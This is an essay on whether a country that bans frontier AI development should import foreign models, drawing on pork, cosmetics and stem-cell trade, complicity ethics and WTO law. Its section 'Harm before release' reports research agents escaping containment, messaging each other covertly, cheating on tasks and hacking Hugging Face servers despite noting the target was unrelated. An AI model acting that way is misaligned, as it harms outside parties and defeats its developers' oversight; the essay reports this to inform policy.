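Industry and animal welfare groups disagree about how much the ban raised costs. The British Pig Executive, an industry body, said that higher welfare standards added 6.4 pence per kilogram. Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, put the cost of moving sows out of stalls at 2 pence, and the RSPCA, an animal charity, said running costs did not rise lastingly. In 2006 British pig meat cost 108.2 pence per kilogram to produce and Danish pig meat 91.3 pence. The ban would therefore explain 38 percent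 of the difference on the British Pig Executive's estimate, 12 percent on Compassion in World Farming's, and none on the RSPCA's.

Much of the rest probably came from differences in productivity. Danish sows weaned an average of 25.9 piglets a year, against 21.4 for British sows. Farmers argued that housing sows in groups made litters smaller, but Sweden had stricter welfare rules than Britain and still produced pork slightly more cheaply.

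Comparing several countries helps separate the effect of welfare rules from Britain's bad luck. In *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade*, Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues studied 13 European countries between 1991 and 2020. For each country, they counted how many of six kinds of welfare rule, including those on housing pregnant sows, had been made much stricter than the EU minimum. They compared changes in these rules with changes in trade, allowing for disease outbreaks, national income and environmental policy.

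Ferguson and colleagues found that each additional strict rule on pig welfare was associated with about 24 percent lower pork exports. They found no effect on imports that was robust across all their methods. Their main estimate was a 10 percent rise, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. A different method, which followed trade before and after each rule change, did find a rise in imports, including after strict rules on housing pregnant sows. One possible reason for the lack of a robust effect is that shoppers prefer domestic meat or value better welfare.

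So the ban probably hurt British farmers, especially as exporters, but is unlikely to have caused most of the decline. This fits what happened after 2013, when the EU limited stalls to the first four weeks of pregnancy. That removed much of Britain's disadvantage, but the British breeding herd didn't recover. It had fallen to 316,000 by June 2025, according to FarmingUK's *UK pig breeding herd hits new low as Defra figures questioned*, though an industry body doubts the figure. Farmers now get much more meat from each sow, and Defra's *Chapter 8* (2025) puts production in 2024 at 920,000 tonnes.

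Some of the suffering moved abroad. Suppose the ban caused a third of the fall in production, or about 139,000 tonnes, and imports from farms with stalls replaced all of it. The leakage, meaning the share of the domestic reduction offset by an increase abroad, would be about 24 percent if half of British pork had come from such farms before the ban, and 12 percent if all of it had. In either case, most of the improvement in welfare would have remained.

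According to Pig World, supermarkets assured farmers that they would require pork from stall-free farms, then bought cheaper imports. The industry body BPEX (2011) complained that imports had risen steadily since 2002 despite retailers' declared support. Some shops did require Danish suppliers to meet British standards, at an extra cost of 5 to 6 pence per kilogram.

Britain still allows imports of pork from farms that use stalls. In January 2026 an MP told the House of Commons that 95 percent of pork imports came from countries where stalls were legal (Westminster Brief, *Agricultural Sector*). In 2008 the government held that WTO rules forbid restricting a product because of how it was made. The British Meat Processors Association still considers a welfare-based import ban very hard to defend (*The illusion of control*, 2026). Such a ban might still be possible, because in 2014 WTO judges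 accepted that public morals could justify the EU's ban on seal products, although they found that its exceptions discriminated unfairly. Victoria Prentis, when farming minister, said that any future British ban on farrowing crates, which confine sows around birth, would apply to imports (Thynne, *Future farrowing crate ban to apply to imports*).

### From a testing ban to a sales ban

The EU did restrict imports of cosmetics tested on animals. A 2003 directive required companies to stop testing finished cosmetics on animals in the EU by September 2004, and ingredients by March 2009. From March 2009, it also banned the sale in the EU of cosmetics newly tested on animals, wherever the testing took place. Until March 2013, the sales ban exempted the tests hardest to replace, such as those for damage to fertility and unborn young.

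With only a testing ban, a French company could have had an ingredient tested on rabbits in another country and then sold the product in Paris. The sales ban removed the reason to do this. It also removed foreign competitors' advantage, because they had to meet the same condition to sell in Europe.

Older ingredients stayed on sale because the ban covered only tests carried out after the deadlines, much like the German cut-off date for stem cells. The EU had postponed an earlier sales ban planned for 1998, but it kept to the 2013 deadline even though scientists had not found replacements for all the tests.

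The number of animals used to test cosmetics in the EU fell from about 9,000 in 2004 to fewer than 400 in 2009. The EU has remained a large net exporter of cosmetics, so the rules didn't ruin its industry. We can't tell from this how many new ingredients companies gave up or how the rules affected import volumes.

The sales ban has gaps. In 2016 the EU's highest court considered ingredients that companies had tested on animals abroad to satisfy Chinese or Japanese law. It ruled that companies may not use the results to prove a product's safety in the EU. A company can therefore still test on animals for the Chinese market and sell the same product in Europe if it has other evidence of safety. EU chemicals law can also require animal tests to protect workers who handle an ingredient.

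### Where AI differs

Italians kept using electricity and Britons kept eating pork, which suggests that a country importing AI would keep most of the benefit. But electricity and pork are standard goods with many producers, while a few companies supply most frontier AI and could charge more for it. The stem cell agreements, which included claims on customers' results, are a better guide to what such suppliers can demand.

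Imported electricity is the closest comparison to an AI service that can be cut off remotely, because an importer can't store much of it and can lose the supply in seconds, as Italy did in 2003. However, Italy generates about 85 percent of its own electricity, while many countries import almost all their frontier AI. A stem cell line is more like an open-weight model, because a laboratory can keep and copy it even if the supplier ends access.

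The stem cell case also shows how quickly old imports can lose their value. After six years, German researchers found the permitted lines inadequate, and AI models become outdated much faster. The problem came from the cut-off date in Germany's import rule, not from the ban on making lines. A country that banned AI development but left imports open would have no such cut-off date.

If a government did require approval for each new model, the dispute over animal feed would be more relevant, because firms waiting for approval would compete with foreign firms already using the model. The same delay would do more damage in AI, because AI models change faster than crop varieties, and European import approvals for crops last ten years.

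British pig farming shows that a government can badly underestimate what a ban will cost producers. This matters much more to a country with a frontier AI developer, such as France, than to one without, such as Norway. The comparison is inexact because Britain made pig farming more expensive but did not forbid it.

The cosmetics rules show that a large market can influence how foreign companies work, but a small importer of AI would have less influence. A sales ban modelled on those rules would also leave AI users without the product, because companies can make shampoo without testing it on animals but can't make a frontier model without training it.

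Most of these cases also tell us little about risks that cross borders, because the harm, such as the suffering of Danish sows, stays in the producing country. Italy is an exception. Closing its own reactors reduced the danger to its people but did not remove it, since an accident at a French reactor could still contaminate Italy. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the danger from a reactor generally falls with distance, while someone could misuse an AI model from anywhere. An imported model can also bring some of its dangers into the country, whereas imported electricity carries no radiation.

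## Is it inconsistent to ban frontier development and buy its products?

Many supporters of a development ban want one because a dangerous AI model could hurt people in any country. If a country forbids frontier training for that reason and then buys the results from California, critics can accuse it of paying for the very thing it condemns. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training frontier models endangers everyone, wherever it takes place.
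2. Buying foreign models helps to pay for such training.
3. A state should not pay others to do what it forbids at home as a danger to everyone.
4. So a state that bans frontier training for this reason should not buy foreign frontier models.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a government that wants to keep buying has to reject at least one of them. The first premise fits some bans better than others, because governments could ban development for different reasons.

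| Purpose of the ban | Does buying foreign models conflict with it? |
|---|---|
| Preventing accidents at home | Not if the danger stays near the place of training |
| Reducing the risk worldwide | Yes, as far as purchases lead to more training |
| Setting an example for a treaty | Partly, because other governments will notice what the country still buys |
| Refusing to take part in a wrong | Yes, unless something outweighs the wrong |

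Actual proposals mix these purposes. Leahy and Alfour support national bans on superintelligence partly because an uncontrollable system could stage a coup in the country that hosts it. Sanders and Casar want a ban at home and agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

The aim of stopping development worldwide is clearest in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that treaty members might have to use force against a country that insisted on trying to build it. A government that believed this could still buy an ordinary model from a company that wasn't trying to build superintelligence, but it could hardly keep paying one that was, since it might one day have to support bombing that company's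 data centre.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The trouble began during training in May and June, when agents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had not allowed either. Some staff noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp what it meant.

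OpenAI then tested the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents that got stuck began looking for the answers on other companies' computers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

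The model that harmed an outside company was not for sale, so a law that regulated only the sale of AI would not have prevented the incident. This supports the first premise and the case for regulating development. It also weakens the idea that a small country can prevent accidents at home by banning training there, because a test in California can reach a server in Oslo as easily as a local test can.

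Woodward and Rogoyski think the main failure was poor containment. They criticise talk of AI "going rogue", as in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), because it distracts from the people who turned off safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, OpenAI had asked the models to find complex routes through a computer system, and the models did so.

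That seems too generous to the models. OpenAI's records show an agent noting that it was attacking an unrelated company, perhaps beyond what its task allowed, and the attack went ahead anyway. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common as training went on. The incident shows that one of the leading developers could not contain its own research, but not that all frontier training endangers outsiders, since better isolation would probably have stopped this break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report that Meta, too, said in August that its AI had hacked another company.

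Some dangers arise only when a model is used. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into helping with espionage against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group needed only access to a finished model, so a development ban in a third country would not have affected the attack.

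### Do customers pay for the training?

Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs, but until recently investors paid for most of the industry's growth. The figures below come from Deutscher's *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and Rijo. The last column is revenue divided by operating costs (revenue plus the operating loss).

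| | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8 billion | 37% |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | 96% |

If a country provides 3 percent of foreign developers' revenue and their training spending follows revenue, its purchases support about 3 percent of that training. Where investors pay most of the costs, the direct share is lower. A country that provided 3 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter would have covered 1.1 percent of the company's costs. But investors put in money because they expect customers later, so the direct share understates what customers contribute.

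Much of each payment also goes toward running the service. OpenAI's gross margin was 39 percent, so about $61 of every $100 it received covered the cost of serving customers, leaving $39 for training and everything else. But at that margin, the $1 trillion economy with a $5 billion AI bill would still leave its suppliers almost $2 billion a year, roughly the expected cost of training one frontier model in late 2027.

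In the short run, training spending doesn't follow revenue closely. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Rijo. Deutscher reports that it planned to spend $518 billion on computing over ten years. Contracts cover 80 percent of that, and Anthropic either can't cancel them or must pay even if it doesn't use the computers. If such a company lost some customers next month, it would have spare computers and might well use them for more training. Over several years, however, lower sales would make it harder to raise money and sign new computing contracts.

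Few figures exist for what each country contributes. Quach and Huang's estimates imply that Japan provides at most 4.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue, South Korea 2.2 percent and Singapore 0.5 percent. According to *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026), the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of use on Anthropic's Claude.ai website in 2025, India for 7.2 percent, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea for 3.7 percent each. In Anthropic's own sample from November 2025, India's share was down to 5.8 percent.

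Use is a poor guide to revenue, though. Americans accounted for about a fifth of use but two thirds of Anthropic's revenue. If other countries provided the remaining third in proportion to their use, Japan and South Korea would each account for about 1.6 percent of revenue, and India about 3 percent. India's actual share is probably lower because its users have less to spend. Eastmoney also reports that subscriptions brought in less than 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and website use is weak evidence about the companies that build Claude into their own software.

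A large importer might provide roughly 3 percent. Norway, with about half a percent of the world economy, probably provides less than 1 percent.

### How much training would reappear abroad?

Leakage works the same way for AI training as for pork:

leakage = rise in foreign training ÷ fall in domestic training

If a ban removes 100 units of training at home and foreign training rises by 30, leakage is 30 percent and world training falls by 70 units.

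The rise abroad can have different causes. Suppose 20 of the 30 units appear because developers move their staff and investment to another country, and 10 because customers of the developers that shut down switch to foreign ones. Banning imports would prevent only the 10, because the developers who moved would sell to somebody else.

The country's existing purchases don't count as leakage, because the ban didn't cause them, but they may matter more than leakage does. Suppose foreign developers carry out 2,000 units of training, and the country already provided 3 percent of their revenue before the ban. If training is proportional to revenue, those purchases support 60 units.

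| Policy | Fall in world training |
|---|---|
| Development ban with free imports | 70 units |
| Development and import bans, if training follows revenue fully | 140 units |
| Development and import bans, if training falls only a quarter as much as revenue | 95 units |

In this invented case, an import ban could double the policy's effect. A country like Norway has no frontier training to remove, so its development ban would cause no leakage and have no immediate effect on world training. Any influence such a country has on the amount of training today comes from what it buys.

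Nobody has measured leakage for AI, but economists have long estimated it for carbon emissions. They usually run a model of the world economy with and without a climate policy in one region, then compare emissions elsewhere. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 such studies and found that typical estimates ran from 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. When the modelled policy also charged for the carbon in imports, the mean fell to 6 percent.

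The method is more useful here than the numbers. Carbon models include the effect of fuel prices. When one region burns less coal, coal gets cheaper and other regions burn more. AI chips could work the same way. If chipmakers are already producing all they can, the chips that a British laboratory gives up will go to the next buyer, and leakage could approach 100 percent for a year or two. It should fall later, because companies will build fewer chip factories if demand is lower. Foreign developers might also progress more slowly without British research to copy, which would make leakage lower than an estimate based only on chips.

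Carbon is also simpler because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. The danger from AI may depend more on how capable the most advanced model is than on the total amount of training. In that case, closing a laboratory well behind the leaders would reduce the risk very little, while paying the leaders could increase it. Unrestricted imports would then be harder to defend for a government that aims to lower the risk worldwide.

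### Complicity and hypocrisy

Some people would object to buying these services even if the purchases had no measurable effect on training, much as they would object to buying clothes made by forced labour. They think a state shouldn't take part in a wrong, however small its part.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) set out minimum conditions for complicity in someone else's wrongdoing. The contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. The contributor must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that it is contributing and that the other's act is wrong. It doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims.

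A country that bans frontier training but buys the models comes close to meeting all of these conditions. It buys voluntarily, developers' accounts show where some of the money goes, and its own law makes it hard to claim ignorance of the danger. A neighbour that buys the same models but thinks frontier training is acceptable could at least say that it saw nothing wrong. But the ban doesn't prove that training abroad is wrong. A government might forbid training at home because its regulators couldn't supervise a laboratory, and accept that a better-equipped country could.

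In Lepora and Goodin's account, blame for complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is, how much it contributes and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. If frontier training risks killing everyone, the wrong is enormous, but a single importer's contribution is small. The importer's purpose varies with what it buys. A hospital that subscribes to an existing model doesn't need a more powerful one, whereas a ministry that signs a five-year contract for access to each new model wants the training to continue.

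Governments can also become more than customers. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book's framework, gives the example of consultants who become joint perpetrators by adapting a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. A country that banned training at home and then invested in a training centre abroad in return for early access would be in a similar position.

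Each contribution is small, which raises a problem that the philosopher Christopher Kutz has examined. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, people usually think they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. Yet a group can do great harm that would have happened without any one of its members. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* describes one response, that a customer who knowingly joins in a wrong can be complicit even if the purchase changes nothing. That response fits gang members better than customers such as Norway's hospitals, which don't plan training runs with OpenAI and "join in" mostly by paying.

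Hypocrisy is a separate complaint about whether a country may criticise others. In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways people can lose the standing to condemn someone, by having done the same thing or by being involved in the wrong they condemn. OpenAI couldn't accuse Norway of training frontier models, but it could point out that Norway helps to pay for them. This would embarrass a Norwegian minister who called the training reckless, but the minister might still be right, because Norway's payments don't make the training any safer.

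Complicity also doesn't settle what the country should do. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. The third premise is therefore too strong. A state has a reason not to pay for what it forbids as a danger to everyone, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### What a buyer could reply

Foreign customers together provide about a third of Anthropic's revenue. A small importer such as Norway can correctly argue that its own spending has almost no effect on frontier development, but every importer can make the same argument.

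Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each country would like the others to bear the cost of reducing the danger. Suppose the $1 trillion economy stops importing AI. After ten years, it forgoes the net gain calculated earlier, $46 billion a year. Suppose this reduces AI training worldwide, and the expected harm from it, by 1 percent. The country makes up a little under 1 percent of the world economy, so it receives less than a hundredth of the benefit.

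For a country considering only its own interests, it is worthwhile to stop buying only if the expected harm from frontier training is above roughly $550 trillion a year, more than four times world output. For the world as a whole, stopping is worthwhile if the expected harm is above $4.6 trillion a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 38 years of world output would be enough. So a government that takes extinction seriously could believe that all countries should stop buying but that it would be foolish to stop alone.

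Its second reply would be that abstaining hurts its own people. This reply is strong in the case of hospitals and anyone who has to defend a computer network. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Delangue's company relies on open AI development, so he is hardly neutral, but the call is striking coming from the victim of an AI attack.

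Abstaining costs less, however, if the country uses free open-weight models instead. In the earlier example, switching to them would cost the country about $10 billion a year, before counting the subscriptions it saved or the cost of running the open model. A firm that downloads free weights pays the developer nothing, though its use may help the developer attract investors. So a government can stop most of the payments without giving up most of the benefit. This would not satisfy someone who objects to profiting from dangerous training at all.

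Buyers can also try to improve what they pay for. *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* recounts the long-standing claim of anti-sweatshop campaigners that buying sweatshop goods gives people a special responsibility to help reform the industry. Lawford-Smith, in *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal*, distinguishes being to blame for a harm from being the right party to do something about it. A government is much better placed to act than a shopper, because it can write safety terms into large contracts, publish them and persuade other governments to adopt them. But this reply works only for a government that does so, since expressing concern while buying on the supplier's standard terms changes nothing.

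The effect on treaty negotiations is harder to judge. For a country with a 2 percent chance of hosting a developer, a development ban costs about 0.01 percent of income a year on the earlier figures, too little to do much to convince Washington and Beijing that the country is serious. Giving up imports as well would be far more convincing, because it would cost more than 4 percent of income after ten years. But a country that has already stopped buying can no longer use the threat of stopping as leverage.

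A conditional promise might work better. Importers could borrow the threshold from Leahy and Alfour's proposed agreements and promise to stop buying from developers outside a treaty once countries that provide, say, half of those developers' foreign revenue had made the same promise. That would be about a sixth of Anthropic's total revenue. The promise would become less believable as each country's firms grew more dependent on foreign models, so it would be better for governments to make it early.

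### Four rules at the border

A government that bans frontier development has several options for imports, and some are easier to defend against the charge of inconsistency than others. The costs below are for the $1 trillion economy.

| Rule | Effect on foreign training | Cost to users at home |
|---|---|---|
| Free import | Purchases continue to support it | None |
| Import only from developers that meet safety conditions | Could make it safer, if somebody can check | Fewer suppliers and some delay. A six-month delay costs about $2.5 billion a year |
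| Import only of models trained before a set date | Little, because payments for old models can fund new ones | Models that fall another year behind every year |
| No import | Ends the country's support | Most of the gain from AI, about $46 billion a year after ten years |

Free import is consistent with a ban that aims only to keep dangerous laboratories out of the country. It is also easy to defend if the country's purchases have no effect on training. A government with wider aims that allows free import has little answer to the charge of inconsistency.

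A country can better answer the charge of inconsistency by setting safety conditions on imports, but only if the conditions cover developers as well as their products. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use, so OpenAI would never have submitted it to a foreign regulator. A regulator that examined only models on sale could have approved all of them in July while the attack was going on.

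The conditions would therefore have to cover how a company trains and tests its models. They might require the company to isolate its tests from the internet, report incidents within days and let outsiders investigate. OpenAI has already promised stricter isolation and more monitoring, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident themselves. An import rule could make such voluntary steps mandatory and shut companies that don't comply out of the market.

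The weak point of allowing imports under conditions is checking that the developer meets them. A company's own certificate isn't enough, because in early July OpenAI's leaders could have signed one in good faith without knowing what their agents had been doing. Norway can't send inspectors into a Californian laboratory unless the company agrees, and the company may not agree for the sake of 1 percent of its revenue. Importing countries would have more influence if they adopted common conditions and accepted the same independent auditors.

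A cut-off date works less well for AI than it did for Germany's stem cell imports. It gives developers no reason to train a new model for that country, but the company selling the old model is usually training the next one and can spend the revenue on it. To avoid funding new models, the country would have to use only old models whose weights are free to download. Its users would then bear the full disadvantage of outdated models.

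Banning imports altogether is the most consistent rule for a government that regards frontier training as a grave wrong, but it is also the rule most likely to make voters repeal the whole policy.

### What trade law allows

Free import doesn't break WTO rules, because they protect foreign suppliers from discrimination and let a country be stricter with its own producers. The other import policies restrict trade, and whether they are legal depends partly on what the country has promised.

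Hosted AI is most naturally classed as a service, and under the WTO's services agreement each country lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers. In US-Gambling, Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept its online casinos from serving customers in the United States. The United States said it had never agreed to open its gambling market. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that an American promise on "other recreational services" included gambling, and that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. Many governments made promises on computer services in the 1990s, and judges could decide that these include AI, though nobody had frontier models in mind then.

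A country that breaks such a promise can still rely on exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The Appellate Body accepted that the American gambling laws were necessary for this purpose. It also held that the United States didn't have to negotiate with Antigua first, because talks might have failed. But the United States hadn't shown that it treated foreign companies fairly, because another of its laws appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

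A development ban would make it much harder to accuse a government of protectionism if it also kept out foreign frontier models. If its own laboratories went on training such models, other countries could accuse it of protecting them from competition. Even with a ban, the government would still have to treat old domestic models and similar foreign ones alike.

The 2014 ruling on the EU's seal ban, known as EC-Seal Products, supports restrictions based on what happens abroad. Canada and Norway brought the case, and most of the hunting took place outside the EU. The judges recognised moral concerns that included Europeans' part, as consumers, in sustaining a market for products of cruel hunts. This is very close to the argument from complicity, so a government could plausibly say that its citizens don't want to pay for dangerous training in another country.

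Canada also objected that the EU tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and other hunts. The Appellate Body replied that governments may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns. Trade law therefore requires less consistency than a philosopher might, as long as the country doesn't discriminate unfairly between suppliers.

The EU failed on that point because of its exception for Inuit hunts. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for it, but very few of Canada's did. Safety conditions for AI would have the same fault if American developers could meet them easily and equally careful Chinese developers could not. A cut-off date formally treats everyone alike, but the government would have to explain why a model from the week before the date is acceptable and one from the week after is not. An outright import ban is even-handed but harder to defend as necessary,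 because a complainant can argue that safety conditions would restrict trade less.

The WTO might not be able to enforce a ruling. After winning its case, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate against $3.4 billion of American trade a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A small country that restricted American AI would probably have more to fear from direct pressure, like the pressure that made Canada drop its digital services tax.
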